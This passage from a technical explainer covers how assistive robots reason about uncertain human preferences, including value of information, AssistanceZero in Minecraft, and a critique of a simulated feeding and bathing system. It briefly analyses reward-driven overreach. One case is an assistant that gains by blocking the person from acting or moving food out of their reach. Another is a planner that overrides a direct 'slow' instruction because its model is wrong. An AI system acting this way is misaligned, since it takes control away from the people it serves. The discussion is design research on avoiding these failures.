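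The behaviour model gives $P$, the probability of each response to this robot action, and the utility model gives the total reward $Q$ and the belief $b(\theta)$.

During feeding, the relevant response is whether the bite ends in a hard contact. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.7 to feeding person A and 0.3 to feeding person B, who has sore gums. The fast approach then has four possible outcomes, because the bite may or may not end in a hard contact for each person.

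| Person | Hard contact? | Probability | Score | Probability × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 0.49 | −4 | −1.96 |
| A | Yes | 0.21 | −14 | −2.94 |
| B | No | 0.21 | −4 | −0.84 |
| B | Yes | 0.09 | −44 | −3.96 |

The last column adds up to −9.7. The same sum for the slow approach is −8.95, so the robot goes slowly, even though it is probably feeding A, who would be better off with the fast approach. A hard contact with B has a probability of only 9% but accounts for 41% of the expected loss. The robot should go fast only if the probability it assigns to feeding B is below 0.2.

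A robot that acted only on its best guess would treat the person as A, go fast and lose 0.75 points a bite on average. It would also overlook compromises, such as the 6-second approach with a 0.13 chance of contact. That approach scores −7.3 for A and −11.2 for B. It averages −8.47 under this belief, better than either of the other approaches, although it is not the best option for either A or B.

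### When a question is worth asking

If the robot could choose only the fast or slow approach and knew whom it was feeding, it would go fast for A and slowly for B. Its expected score would be 0.7 × −7 + 0.3 × −10 = −7.9. That is 1.05 points better than the −8.95 it can expect without knowing the person's type, so asking about the type can raise the expected score by at most 1.05 points for one bite.

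Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give the general formula. If $V(b)$ is the expected score of the best action under belief $b$, and $b_y$ is the belief after answer $y$, the value of a question $q$ is

$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_y P(y \mid q, b)\, V(b_y) - V(b).$$

The robot asks only if the answer is worth more than the penalty for asking. A person's answer is worth less than the upper limit because people sometimes choose badly. If the robot offers both approaches, the answer is worth 0.85 points a bite when the person's rationality parameter $\beta$ is 1, and 0.19 when $\beta$ is 0.2.

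If asking the question takes five seconds and so loses 5 points, it isn't worth doing before the last bite. But the robot can use the answer for the rest of the meal, so asking is worthwhile with at least six bites left if $\beta = 1$, and at least 27 if $\beta = 0.2$. Asking is less valuable when the robot has a good compromise, such as the 6-second approach, which reduces the value of even a perfect answer to 0.57 points a bite.

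A robot can be very uncertain and still have no reason to ask. Suppose it knows that a contact lowers the person's utility by either 20 or 40 points, with equal probability. An answer could provide a full bit of information, but the slow approach is better than the fast one in both cases, so the answer would not change the robot's choice. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) gives a related condition: a question has no positive information value if the answer changes neither the agent's beliefs, nor what it is permitted to do, nor the value of its later actions. "May I wipe your chin?" can therefore be worth asking even when the robot is nearly sure of the answer, because the answer can give it permission.

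Rules based on uncertainty, such as the entropy threshold in the cooking robot of Ghose and colleagues, ignore these differences. At probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the entropy is 88% of its maximum, so a feeding robot with a threshold of 80% would ask before the last bite as readily as before the first. Dong and colleagues compared their rule with agents that keep asking questions until their confidence passes a threshold. The tasks had different stakes, with 1 point for guessing an animal and 10 for a correct medical diagnosis. Their rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, which varied the task and the penalty for each question.

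The robot can also act first and let the person correct it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) adds this possibility to the calculation. Its assistant, a language model, simulates the answer to each question and the correction that might follow each action, then compares asking with acting. On household tasks where corrections were not possible, the assistant satisfied 56–59% of the simulated users' preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. In a separate question-answering task where users could easily correct the assistant, it often calculated that asking first had no advantage.

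Corrections are less cheap at the table. Suppose the robot tries one fast bite, after which B would ask it to slow down and A would not. Over a meal of 30 bites, the expected scores are:

| Plan | Expected score for the meal |
|---|---|
| Go slowly throughout | −268.5 |
| Ask once (5 points, perfect answer), then adapt | −242.0 |
| Try one fast bite, then adapt | −238.8 |

The trial bite has the highest average utility because the person is more likely to be A, who enjoys it. If the person is B, the trial loses 6 points while the question loses only 5, and B never agreed to be tested. A robot that maximises expected utility would still offer the bite unless the engineer penalises or forbids testing people without asking.

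### Planning as if the uncertainty will vanish

The table above shows three plans for one hidden fact. A full plan has to cover every sequence of robot actions and human responses, and the belief that would follow each one. Researchers call this planning problem a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), and nobody can solve one exactly in real time for a robot arm.

Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, use an approximation. Their user steers a robot arm towards one of several objects while the robot adds help. The robot plans as if it will learn the user's goal right after its next action. It then needs only the cost of reaching each goal when the goal is known, weighted by its belief:

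$$Q(b, a, u) = \sum_g b(g)\, Q_g(x, a, u).$$

Here $x$ is the position of the arm, $u$ is the user's joystick input, and $Q_g$ is the remaining cost if the goal is $g$. The robot picks the action $a$ with the lowest total. If the bowl and the cup are both straight ahead, moving forward lowers the cost for both, so the robot moves forward before it has inferred which one the user wants. Earlier systems that waited for high confidence in one goal would have left the user to steer alone.

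This robot never acts just to learn. In the 30-bite meal, it scores a fast first bite at −9.7 and a slow one at −8.95. It then adds the same 29 bites at −7.9 to both, because it assumes it will know the person's type by the second bite whichever it chooses, so it chooses the slow bite. At the second bite it still doesn't know the type, but it makes the same assumption and goes slowly again, and this repeats until the meal ends. It won't ask a question either, because asking would lose it 5 points and it expects to get the information anyway.

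Javdani and colleagues accept this because a joystick user constantly sends new input, so the robot learns without having to seek information. They also expect that constant questions would frustrate people. Their assumption suits joystick control better than a meal, where the person may sit still for most of each bite. Methods that steer people towards revealing choices drop the assumption. In an example from Ghose and colleagues, a guide robot routes a pedestrian past informative junctions.

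A robot that shares control can also become overconfident by treating its own movements as evidence of what the user wants. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.6 to the bowl being the user's goal and moves its arm towards the bowl. If that movement is twice as likely when the bowl is the goal, updating on it raises the probability to 0.75 after one step and 0.86 after two, although the user has done nothing. Javdani and colleagues avoid this by updating the probability only on the user's own inputs.

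Many shared-autonomy systems use a simpler scheme, in which the arm executes a mixture of two commands:

$$a = (1 - \gamma)\, h + \gamma\, w,$$

where $h$ is the person's command, $w$ is the robot's and $\gamma$ is the robot's share of control. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, prove that the best $\gamma$ falls as the robot becomes less sure of the goal and rises as the surroundings get tighter. (The proof assumes, among other things, that more help is worth more in tight spaces.) Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, set the balance directly from the entropy of the belief, which at 0.7 and 0.3 would give the person's command 88% of the weight.

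Farhadi and colleagues also derive an expression for the loss caused by uncertainty about the person's goal. The loss grows with the square of the distance between the help each goal calls for and the compromise the robot chooses, so doubling that distance makes the loss about four times as large. If a large glass and a small pill bottle need nearly the same help, confusing them causes little loss. The expression compares the compromise with the help the robot would give if it knew the goal, so it measures how much the robot would gain from a perfect answer about the goal. Farhadi and colleagues instead present it as the advantage of using the full belief over a single best guess.

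### AssistanceZero and its 10^400 goals

Averaging over goals one by one is practical when there are only two, such as a bowl and a cup. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant for a game with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, where earlier work on assistance games had handled fewer than 20. A person builds a house in the block-building video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations. The person sees the finished house as a transparent blueprint, while the assistant sees only the blocks and the person's actions. Whenever either of them places or removes a block, both receive +1 if the change brings the structure closer to the blueprint and −1 if it moves the structure further away.

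The researchers first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard form of reinforcement learning that tries actions and repeats those that led to more reward. An assistant trained with PPO easily learned to build houses when it had the blueprint. The assistant didn't help when the blueprint was hidden from it. A simulated person needed 203 actions to build a house with the assistant and 200 alone.

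The likely reason is that PPO had to learn both to guess the house and to act on its guesses from a single, very noisy reward. The reward also depended on what the person did, and even a sensible guess was sometimes wrong. The clearest pattern early in training was that placing or breaking a block usually lost points, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing.

To make the assistant more active, the researchers rewarded it only for its own blocks and added a training signal for correct ones. The best version built 7% of the house. They warn that this reward could be dangerous because the assistant may gain by stopping the person from acting and doing the work itself. If ten correct blocks remain, the shared reward is 10 whoever places them. An assistant rewarded only for its own blocks gets 10 if it bars the doorway and builds alone, but 5 if the two share the work equally. A feeding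 robot rewarded for each mouthful it delivers would likewise gain by moving a sandwich out of reach of someone who could have picked it up.

AssistanceZero keeps the shared reward and separates prediction from choosing actions. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman play at Go and chess by searching through possible moves. AlphaZero's search requires the position that follows each move and the reward the move brings. The assistant has neither, because the next position depends on the person and the reward depends on the blueprint, which the assistant can't see. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore gave the network four outputs. The first two, which come from AlphaZero, suggest promising actions and estimate how well the rest of the game will go. The third gives the probability of each block type at each location in the finished house, and the fourth gives the probability of each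 action the person might take next.

Each round of the search runs as follows:

1. The search picks an action for the assistant, favouring actions that have scored well so far or that it has rarely tried.
2. It draws a response for the person from the human-action output.
3. It adds both actions to the history $h$, which gives a new history $h'$, and estimates the reward by averaging over possible houses: $\hat{R} = \sum_\theta R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)\, \hat{p}(\theta \mid h')$.
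4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a history it hasn't seen, estimates the value of continuing from there, and passes the total back to the earlier actions.

Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.8 that an empty spot should hold wood. Placing wood there has an expected reward of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so it is worth doing. At a probability of 0.4, the expected reward is −0.2, so waiting is better. The person's simulated response also changes the probabilities used later in the search. An action can therefore score well partly because the person's response to it will be informative, which is impossible under hindsight optimization.

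With this assistant, the simulated person needed 158 actions instead of 200, and the assistant built 27% of the house. The pair also completed more of the house in the time allowed, 80% compared with 71%. Switching off the search after training made no difference, so the benefit of the search came from teaching the network which actions to suggest. A version without memory of earlier actions was useless, as one would expect when the person's past actions are the only evidence about the blueprint.

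### Which simulated person to train with

An assistant trained with a simulated person may fail with a real one. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of human behaviour to find out which kind to use in training. Two choose actions purely for reward. Three imitate recordings of five people, who built houses alone in nine sessions and with an expert human assistant in nine others. The last three use piKL, in which an imitation network proposes human-like actions and a search favours those that earn more reward.

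| Human model | Prediction error, person alone | Prediction error, person with assistant | House built after 10 min | After 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only, PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 99% | 100% |
| Reward only, AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation, alone sessions | 2.11 | 2.15 | 30% | 58% |
| Imitation, assisted sessions | 2.13 | 2.06 | 40% | 71% |
| Imitation, all sessions | 1.89 | 1.99 | 41% | 71% |
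| piKL, alone sessions | 2.18 | 2.37 | 66% | 82% |
| piKL, assisted sessions | 2.25 | 2.29 | 74% | 92% |
| piKL, all sessions | 1.98 | 2.20 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | – | 80% | 95% |

(The prediction error is higher when the model gave a low probability to what people actually did. The last two columns are for building alone.)

The reward-only models build much faster than people and predict them badly. One of them approximates the noisily rational choice that most of the methods in earlier sections assume. The imitation models predict single actions best but finish too little of the house, because their errors accumulate. One odd block leads to a situation that never came up in the recordings, where the next action is more likely to be odd too. The piKL models predict slightly less well than the imitation models and build at about the same speed as people.

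The researchers then trained an assistant with each model and tested each assistant with all eight models. The piKL models produced the best assistants overall, and the reward-only models produced the worst. The most accurate predictor of the next action was not the best training partner. Developers can combine a black-box predictor with a goal-based one. They should also check how the simulated person behaves over a whole task as well as one step ahead.

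Sixteen people then tested the AssistanceZero assistant trained on the last piKL model. After a practice round, each built the same house four times in varying order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained by imitation, and with an expert human. They were not told which assistant they had. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitation-trained assistant's at 1.7 and the human expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two wrong blocks, it often removed the other wrong ones.

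The imitation-trained assistant was a weak baseline because its only examples of assistance were the nine sessions with the expert. Imitation with far more data might do better. Helping in Minecraft is also easier than feeding a person. The assistant can undo a wrong block with one action, and the researchers know the exact reward formula, so only the blueprint is hidden from the assistant. A feeding robot can't undo a hard contact with the person, and its model of their utility may have the wrong features as well as the wrong weights.

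### People who act to inform the robot

In the human models above, the person acts to build the house, and any information the assistant gains is a by-product. A real person who knows the robot is watching may choose an action for the information it will give the robot. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use a small building game to analyse how a robot should interpret such a person's actions.

Two blocks are stacked, and the person and the robot will each add one, the person first. The wide shape needs both new blocks at the side. The tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. A *literal* robot assumes that the person acts as if building alone. A person who wants the wide shape would then always place a block at the side, and one who wants the tall shape would place it there half the time. Seeing a side block therefore doubles the robot's odds that the person wants the wide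 shape.

Doubling the odds of the wide shape may not be enough. If the robot starts 25% sure of the wide shape, a side block raises that to 40%. The robot still thinks the tall shape is more likely, so it places its own block on top and spoils the wide one. Placing the first block on top would not have helped the person either. Whenever the literal robot starts more than two-thirds sure of the tall shape, a person who wants the wide one cannot get it, however rational the robot assumes people to be.

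A *pragmatic* robot assumes that the person knows how a literal robot interprets blocks. Such a person would put the first block on top if they wanted the tall shape, because only someone who wants the tall shape ever does that. If they put it at the side instead, they must want the wide shape, so the robot's belief in the wide shape goes to 100% after one block, whatever it believed before.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this one extra round of reasoning gives the best possible strategy for the whole game if each goal has actions that signal only that goal and signalling carries no penalty for the person. The uncertainty then vanishes after one step, just as hindsight optimization assumes. Computing time grows only in proportion to the number of goals and the number of actions on each side. They tested the method by calculation, without human participants.

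The proof assumes that people are almost perfectly rational and reason about the robot in the way the robot expects. At the table, suppose someone who wants a drink always leans forward, and someone who wants a bite is equally likely to lean forward or stay still. The robot starts 75% sure that the person wants a bite. A literal robot always brings the fork, and is wrong 25% of the time. A pragmatic robot treats every lean as a request for the cup. It is never wrong with people who know this and lean only when they want a drink, but it is wrong 37.5% of the time with people who don't know. It makes fewer mistakes than the literal robot only if more than a third of its users know.

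Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that a pragmatic robot gives people more control even if its model of them is inaccurate, because it responds more strongly to what they do. People benefit from that control only if they know how the robot will respond. They do learn this, as a later section covers, but a builder could also tell them or provide explicit controls, such as two buttons on the armrest.

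### What practice can guarantee

If neither side knows the code at the start, they could learn one together. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies a game with many rounds. In each round, the person has a preference, which may change between rounds, and takes an action. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds. Both then receive the same reward. The researchers compare the total reward with what the best fixed pair of rules would have earned, one for turning preferences into actions and one for turning actions into responses.

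Even small games have too many such pairs to try them all. With ten preferences, five human actions and five responses, there are $5^{10} \times 5^5$, or about 30 billion, pairs. The researchers prove that two learners who don't share their calculations can approach at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best pair's reward. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share in every game, unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false.

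The guarantee covers the worst case, and many real tasks should go better. After $T$ rounds, the average shortfall from the 63% level shrinks roughly like $T^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If both sides start with a shared codebook that links sequences of human actions to assistant rules, the shortfall shrinks like $T^{-1/2}$, and halving it takes only four times as many. Agreeing on a few signals before the first meal could therefore greatly reduce the practice needed.

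The proof relies on the person rarely changing how they signal while the assistant adapts quickly. This is a sensible approach for a designer, who can make the robot flexible but can't ask a tired person to keep inventing new signals. However, the person in the proof follows a set algorithm, and the assistant sees the exact reward after every round, whereas a feeding robot has to infer how good a bite was from the person's face.

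### How errors spread through the plan

In the sections on prediction and values, an error in one model led to a single bad choice. When a robot plans with both models, an error in one can also stop the robot from correcting the other.

Suppose the behaviour model puts the chance of a hard contact on the fast approach at 0.1, when it is really 0.3. The robot then scores the fast approach at −5 for A and −8 for B, both better than the slow one. It goes fast and loses 0.75 points a bite on average. Because the fast approach seems best for both A and B, the robot also calculates that asking has no value, so its mistake about flinching stops it from finding out what the person wants.

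Suppose the robot offers the choice anyway, and the person picks slow. The robot's belief in B rises from 0.30 to 0.64, but it still calculates that B is better off with the fast approach. It treats the answer as a slip and goes fast, against a clear instruction. The robot had given the answer "slow" a probability of less than 6%, which is the same warning sign described in the section on prediction. But it is safer to treat a direct instruction as a limit on what the planner may choose, so that no error in either model can override it.

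The plan also depends on how people respond to help. *More Than Irrational* (2025) models a user who accepts an assistant's suggestion only when very unsure, and otherwise follows their own policy. Suppose a suggestion loses 2 points for taking the person's attention and gains 6 if they accept it. A planner that assumes everyone accepts will score it at +4. If the person accepts only one time in five, the suggestion is worth −0.8 on average, and the robot will keep interrupting someone who usually ignores it.

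The chance of a prediction error grows with the length of the plan. If a model predicts each step correctly 95% of the time, independently, it gets all 20 steps of a plan right only 36% of the time. Replanning after every action limits the damage, but it can't recover time already spent on the wrong goal. *MindZero* describes a trade-off in a block-building task, where a helper that infers the goal late has little left to help with, but one that commits early to the wrong goal incurs a large penalty when it has to change course.

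Choosing the plan with the highest estimated score also makes errors worse. Suppose ten plans all have a true score of −9, and the robot's estimates are typically off by about a point in either direction. The highest estimate will be about −7.5, and the robot will choose that plan because its error happened to be favourable. Estimates are least reliable for plans the robot has never carried out with this person, so a planner that doesn't correct for this tends to choose them.

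Farhadi and colleagues propose training goal inference and action choice together, so that the robot's success at the task also adjusts how it infers goals. In scenarios with high goal uncertainty, their method completed tasks 23% faster than methods that infer the goal first and then act. But after this training, the probabilities the robot assigns to goals may no longer match how often those goals turn out to be right, so the robot can't safely use them to decide whether to ask the person about their goal. An engineer who trains the two together should also train a separate goal predictor for comparison and check the calibration of both.

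A builder can also measure how close each decision is to changing. With a belief of 0.3 in B and a 0.3 chance of contact, the robot chooses slow over fast. It would switch if its belief in B fell below 0.2, or if the chance of contact fell below 0.26. The margin for contact is only 0.04, which is smaller than the error of many predictors, so the builder should improve the contact estimate before the estimate of the person's values.

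## A complete system for feeding, drinking and bathing in simulation

In *Learning Human-Aware Robot Policies for Adaptive Assistance*, Qin, Ban and colleagues (2024) built a behaviour model and a utility model into one robot. They trained it in simulation to feed a person, give them a drink and wash their arm. The two models are separate modules, so the researchers could leave one out and see how much worse the robot did.

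### The simulated person

Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues (2019) released the simulator Assistive Gym with a paper of the same name. It simulates the physics of a robot arm, the tool it holds and a human body in a wheelchair or on a bed. A few small spheres on a spoon represent food, and a cup of them represents water. Each attempt lasts 20 seconds, divided into 200 steps. The simulator randomly gives each person a tremor, weak joints or a limited range of movement. The person can move only their head during feeding and drinking, and only one arm during bathing.

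The reward has two parts. One scores how well the robot does the task, for example by how close the spoon is to the mouth and whether the food goes in. The other subtracts penalties for things people dislike, such as spilled food, a fast-moving arm or a force above 10 newtons, which is about the weight of a litre of water.

Erickson and colleagues trained two policies together, one for the robot and one for the person, and gave both the same reward. They call this *co-optimisation*. The simulated person learned to help, for example by turning an arm so that the robot could scratch an itch underneath it. For the best robot on each task, replacing a person who kept still with one who learned to help raised success from 88% to 99% in feeding, from 72% to 79% in drinking, and from 24% to 81% in bathing.

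A robot trained this way learns from the person's own penalties, which a real robot could never observe. Qin and colleagues therefore gave the two policies different rewards:

$$r_H = r_{\text{task}} + r_{\text{pref}}(w), \qquad r_R = r_{\text{task}}.$$

The person's reward $r_H$ includes preferences weighted by $w$, while the robot's reward $r_R$ initially includes only the task. For the main feeding experiment, the researchers created four simulated people by varying the weights of three penalties.

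| Simulated person | Force away from the target | Force above 10 newtons | Spills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 10 |

Person 1 dislikes spills and strong forces, person 2 mainly dislikes force, person 3 hardly minds anything, and person 4 cares almost entirely about spills. The robot already has a list of the three quantities to measure and can measure them exactly. Only their weights are hidden, which makes the problem much easier than discovering that someone dislikes something the robot doesn't already measure, such as motor noise.

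### How the robot trains

The robot and the person both learn by proximal policy optimization (PPO), the trial-and-error method that failed to produce a useful Minecraft assistant. Training repeats four steps:

1. The robot and the person attempt the task many times. At every step, the *anticipation module* forecasts the person's movement, and the robot chooses its action using that forecast and its own sensor readings.
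2. The software scores the attempts. The person's score uses the true preference weights, and the robot's score uses the task reward plus an estimate of the person's penalties.
3. Every few rounds, the software retrains the anticipation module on the recorded attempts, and the *utility module* revises its estimate of the weights.
4. PPO adjusts both policies so that each earns more of its own reward.

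The anticipation module $\mathcal{M}$ takes the joint positions of the robot, $p_R$, and of the person, $p_H$, over the last $k$ steps, and predicts the person's positions over the next $k$:

$$\hat{p}_H^{\,t,\,t+k} = \mathcal{M}\big(p_R^{\,t-k,\,t},\; p_H^{\,t-k,\,t}\big).$$

The module looks 10 steps (1 second) ahead during the first 50 steps of an attempt, 8 steps (0.8 seconds) ahead until step 100, and 5 steps (0.5 seconds) ahead after that. Qin and colleagues explain that the robot has to plan for where the head will be when its arm is far away, but needs only small, immediate corrections when the arm is at the mouth. However, the schedule depends on the number of steps elapsed, not on the arm's distance from the mouth. If a spasm makes the robot back away and start again at step 110, the module looks only 0.5 seconds ahead, although the spoon is as far from the mouth as it was at the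 beginning.

The module's input includes the robot's past movement but not its plan, so it cannot produce different forecasts for a fast and a slow approach. The robot can still learn by trial and error which actions work well after a given forecast. The module also receives exact joint positions from the simulator, whereas a real robot would have to estimate them from camera images.

The utility module adapts Palan and colleagues' method for learning from demonstrations, but uses the recorded attempts as the demonstrations, so nobody has to demonstrate anything or answer questions. The module adds up the three kinds of penalty in each attempt. A sampling procedure then moves through candidate weights, visiting the more likely ones more often.

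Early attempts are clumsy and reveal little about anyone's preferences. Qin and colleagues expect behaviour to become more consistent as training goes on, so they keep revising the estimate, mixing each new one with the previous one. In the version that produced most of the single-condition feeding results, the previous estimate seems to have made up 30% of the mix. An estimate's influence would then drop to 9% after two updates and below 3% after three.

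The software applies the estimated penalties only once the robot reaches a certain success rate, and then scales them by the latest rate. If the scale is simply that rate, a robot that succeeds in 60% of its tests treats a spill as 60% as bad as it estimates. This gate is useful early in training, when a robot that loses points whenever it touches the person may learn to stay away, much as the Minecraft assistant learned to leave the blocks alone. But the gate also relies on the assumption that the person would always put the task first. Someone with sore gums may prefer a missed bite to a hard contact, and the gate gives this preference the least weight when the robot is least skilled.

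### Results against a robot that ignores preferences

The main baseline is a robot that also learns by PPO but has neither module and only ever receives the task reward.

| Task | Baseline: success | Both modules: success | Baseline: person's reward | Both modules: person's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding (average of four people) | 98.8% | 100% | 109.1 | 118.7 |
| Drinking | 90% | 100% | 344.2 | 415.4 |
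| Bathing | 15% | 60% | 123.6 | 148.6 |

In the drinking task, the spill penalty fell from 53 to 16.5. The robot with both modules fed the person successfully in every test on each of four commercial arms, while the baseline succeeded in between 85% and 100% of tests. The person's reward rose by 27 points on the Jaco arm but by only 3 on the PR2.

Two other standard learning algorithms, TD3 and MADDPG, did worse than PPO in feeding on average across the four simulated people. TD3 still beat PPO on two of the four arms, by 14 points of the person's reward on the Jaco and by 3 on the Sawyer. MADDPG succeeded in only 2.5% of feeding attempts, so PPO's lead over it is weak evidence that PPO performs well.

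Qin and colleagues do not report the number of test attempts. The success rates for single conditions are all multiples of 5%, which would fit 20 attempts each, and 98.8% would fit 79 successes out of 80. If that guess is right, the bathing result is 12 successes against 3, and a gap that large would appear less than 1% of the time if the two robots were equally good. The gaps in drinking (20 against 18) and feeding (80 against 79) could easily be due to chance.

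The number of training runs is also missing, which matters more because reinforcement learning can produce quite different policies from different random starts. Erickson and colleagues trained each of their policies three times and kept the best. Without repeated runs, nobody can tell how much of the improvement in bathing came from the modules rather than a lucky start. Even 60% is below the 81% that Erickson and colleagues reached in bathing, although their best robot for that task was a different arm and had access to the person's penalties.

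Qin and colleagues also trained a robot by co-optimisation on the feeding task, with the person's true penalties in its reward. The person's reward was then 116.0, so hiding the preferences had lowered it by about 7 points in the baseline. With both modules, the reward was above 116.0, although that robot never saw the true weights. The co-optimised robot had no anticipation module, so its result is not an upper limit. It spilled a little less than the robot with both modules but pressed too hard more often, even though it was trained on the true penalty for doing so. Inferring the weights therefore can't explain why the robot with both modules was gentler. The reason must be the forecasts, some other part of the training, or chance.

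The paper says that the system improves efficiency, but it measures only the person's reward, the three penalties and the success rate, not how long a bite or a bath took. A peer-reviewed version appeared in a robotics journal as *Learning Human-Aware Robot Policies for Adaptive Assistance* (2025). Its abstract claims higher task success and better alignment with human preferences "in simulated environments", and no longer claims gains in efficiency or user satisfaction. The new claims are closer to what the 2024 experiments measured.

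### What each module contributed

Qin and colleagues trained a feeding robot with the anticipation module alone to separate the effects of the two modules. Adding the three penalties back to the person's reward gives the last column below, which is mostly task reward.

| Robot | Person's reward | Spill penalty | Penalty for force off target | High-force penalty | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
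| Baseline | 109.1 | −2.7 | −1.4 | −4.6 | 117.8 |
| Anticipation only | 118.2 | −2.9 | −0.7 | −4.6 | 126.4 |
| Both modules | 118.7 | −0.7 | −0.5 | −0.3 | 120.1 |

The anticipation module accounts for nearly all of the gain in the person's reward. It raised the total by 9.1 points, and the utility module added 0.4. The utility module had two large effects that nearly cancelled out, reducing the penalties by 6.8 points and lowering the rest of the reward by 6.3. With this module, the robot fed the person more gently but received less reward for the feeding itself.

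The robot may have slowed down, which would have lowered its task reward because that reward depends partly on how close the spoon is to the mouth. Completion times would show whether this happened. The trade-off was close to neutral for the simulated people, because their reward functions already include how much they dislike spills and force. A builder might still choose the gentler robot for real people, who could dislike hard contact more than the simulator assumes.

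The high-force column needs a correction because the main results and the ablation appear to use different scales. The baseline's penalty is −4.645 in the main results and −18.581 in the ablation, for otherwise the same robot. The second number is almost exactly four times the first, so it is probably the sum over the four simulated people and the first is the average. The table above uses the average.

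The figure for anticipation alone, −4.642, appears only in the ablation and could be an average or a sum. If it is an average, anticipation did nothing to reduce strong forces, and the whole reduction came from the utility module. If it is a sum, the average is −1.2, and anticipation alone removed about three quarters of the penalty. The utility module's combined effect on all three penalties would then be 3.3 points instead of 6.8.

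Another problem is that the drop in high-force penalties, averaged over the four simulated people, may come mostly from person 2. The penalties appear to include each person's weights, and person 2's weight for strong forces is ten times person 1's and a thousand times that of the other two. If the robot pressed equally hard on all four, person 2 would account for 91% of the average.

A further experiment gives a rough idea of the noise. Qin and colleagues varied the share of the old estimate in the utility module and measured the person's reward in one feeding condition. With shares of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, the reward was 103.7, 111.0, 108.1 and 113.7. They conclude that merging helps. But the reward rises, falls and rises again, which suggests that it varies by several points between training runs. A gain of 0.4 points is far too small to detect amid that variation, and even the 9.1-point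 gain from anticipation is smaller than the 10-point gap between the best and worst of these four runs.

### What the utility module learns from

The ablation shows that the robot behaves differently with a utility module, but not that the module learned what any particular person values. All four simulated people dislike spills and force to some degree, so a robot with a fixed, moderate penalty for each would also spill less and press less hard. Qin and colleagues did not include such a robot or compare the estimated weights with the true ones, which they had chosen themselves.

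The printed formulas do not help. In the formula of Palan and colleagues, the candidate weights multiply the features of each demonstration. Qin and colleagues instead print

$$P(\hat{w}_H \mid \xi^D, t) = \exp\Big(\sum_j \phi_{\text{pref}}(\xi_j)\Big),$$

which has no weights on the right-hand side. Taken literally, it gives every candidate the same probability, whatever happened in the attempts. The formula for merging old and new estimates then combines this expression with itself. A third formula, for the sampling procedure, does contain the candidate weights, but it is not the logarithm of the formula that Palan and colleagues use. These may only be slips in writing up, and anyone who wants to reuse the module should check the released code. But even a module that learned nothing could have reduced the penalties, as long as it drew positive weights at random.

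Suppose the software does use the formula of Palan and colleagues, with its rationality parameter $\beta_D$ set to 1. There is still a difficulty, because the robot holds the spoon. Take two possible people, one with a weight of 0.8 for spills and 0.6 for strong forces, and one with these weights swapped. They are equally likely at first. The robot, still a beginner, spills ten pieces of food and presses too hard once. The first person would score this at −8.6 and the second at −6.8, so the robot's belief in the second person rises to

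$$\frac{e^{-6.8}}{e^{-6.8} + e^{-8.6}} \approx 0.86.$$

The robot now assigns an 86% probability to the person minding force more than spills, based only on its own spills. This estimate gives it less reason to avoid spilling, and if it then spills more, the next estimate will give spills even less weight. In the experiments, spills fell when the researchers added the utility module, so this feedback loop did not dominate. But even without the loop, a robot could still have the wrong weights for the person it is helping.

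Palan and colleagues could treat a movement as evidence about the person because the person had chosen it. But a simulated person who can only turn their head has little influence on spills or force. Even a perfect record of those head movements could not separate what the person wants from how they choose, because behaviour alone is not enough to do so, as an earlier section explained.

Another problem is that the module only searches for weight vectors of length at most 1, as Palan and colleagues did. This limit is harmless when every weight is unknown, because only the ratios between weights matter then, but here the task reward has a fixed weight. Persons 1 and 4 have a spill weight of 10, so an estimate of at most 1 understates the importance of spills relative to getting the food in by at least a factor of ten.

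### A partner who learned alongside the robot

The simulated person is a policy trained together with the robot, so each could adapt to the other. High success may mean that the robot learned to help, that the person learned to make the job easy, or both. He, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learning Representations that Enable Generalization in Assistive Tasks* that if the simulated person in a bathing task learns to turn their arm under the robot's tool, the robot may only have to keep the tool on the forearm. A real person with muscle weakness may not be able to turn their arm this way.

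Qin and colleagues also say that the robot infers preferences "on the fly", but it does so during training, which took about 12 hours of computing for the feeding task. A real person could not take part in comparable training. Erickson and colleagues trained each Assistive Gym policy on 50,000 attempts, which would take 278 hours of continuous feeding at 20 seconds per attempt. To be useful at someone's first meal, the robot has to learn from other people beforehand and then adapt within a few bites.

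He and colleagues tested for this directly. Their robot scratched an itch at a spot on the arm that only the simulated person knew. The researchers reserved people whose itch was in one quarter of the area for testing. In the simplest version, their method scored 0.75 with familiar people and 0.48 with new ones, where 1 is the score of a robot that knows the spot. In the hardest version, where people also differed in how much they moved, it scored 0.34 and 0.25.

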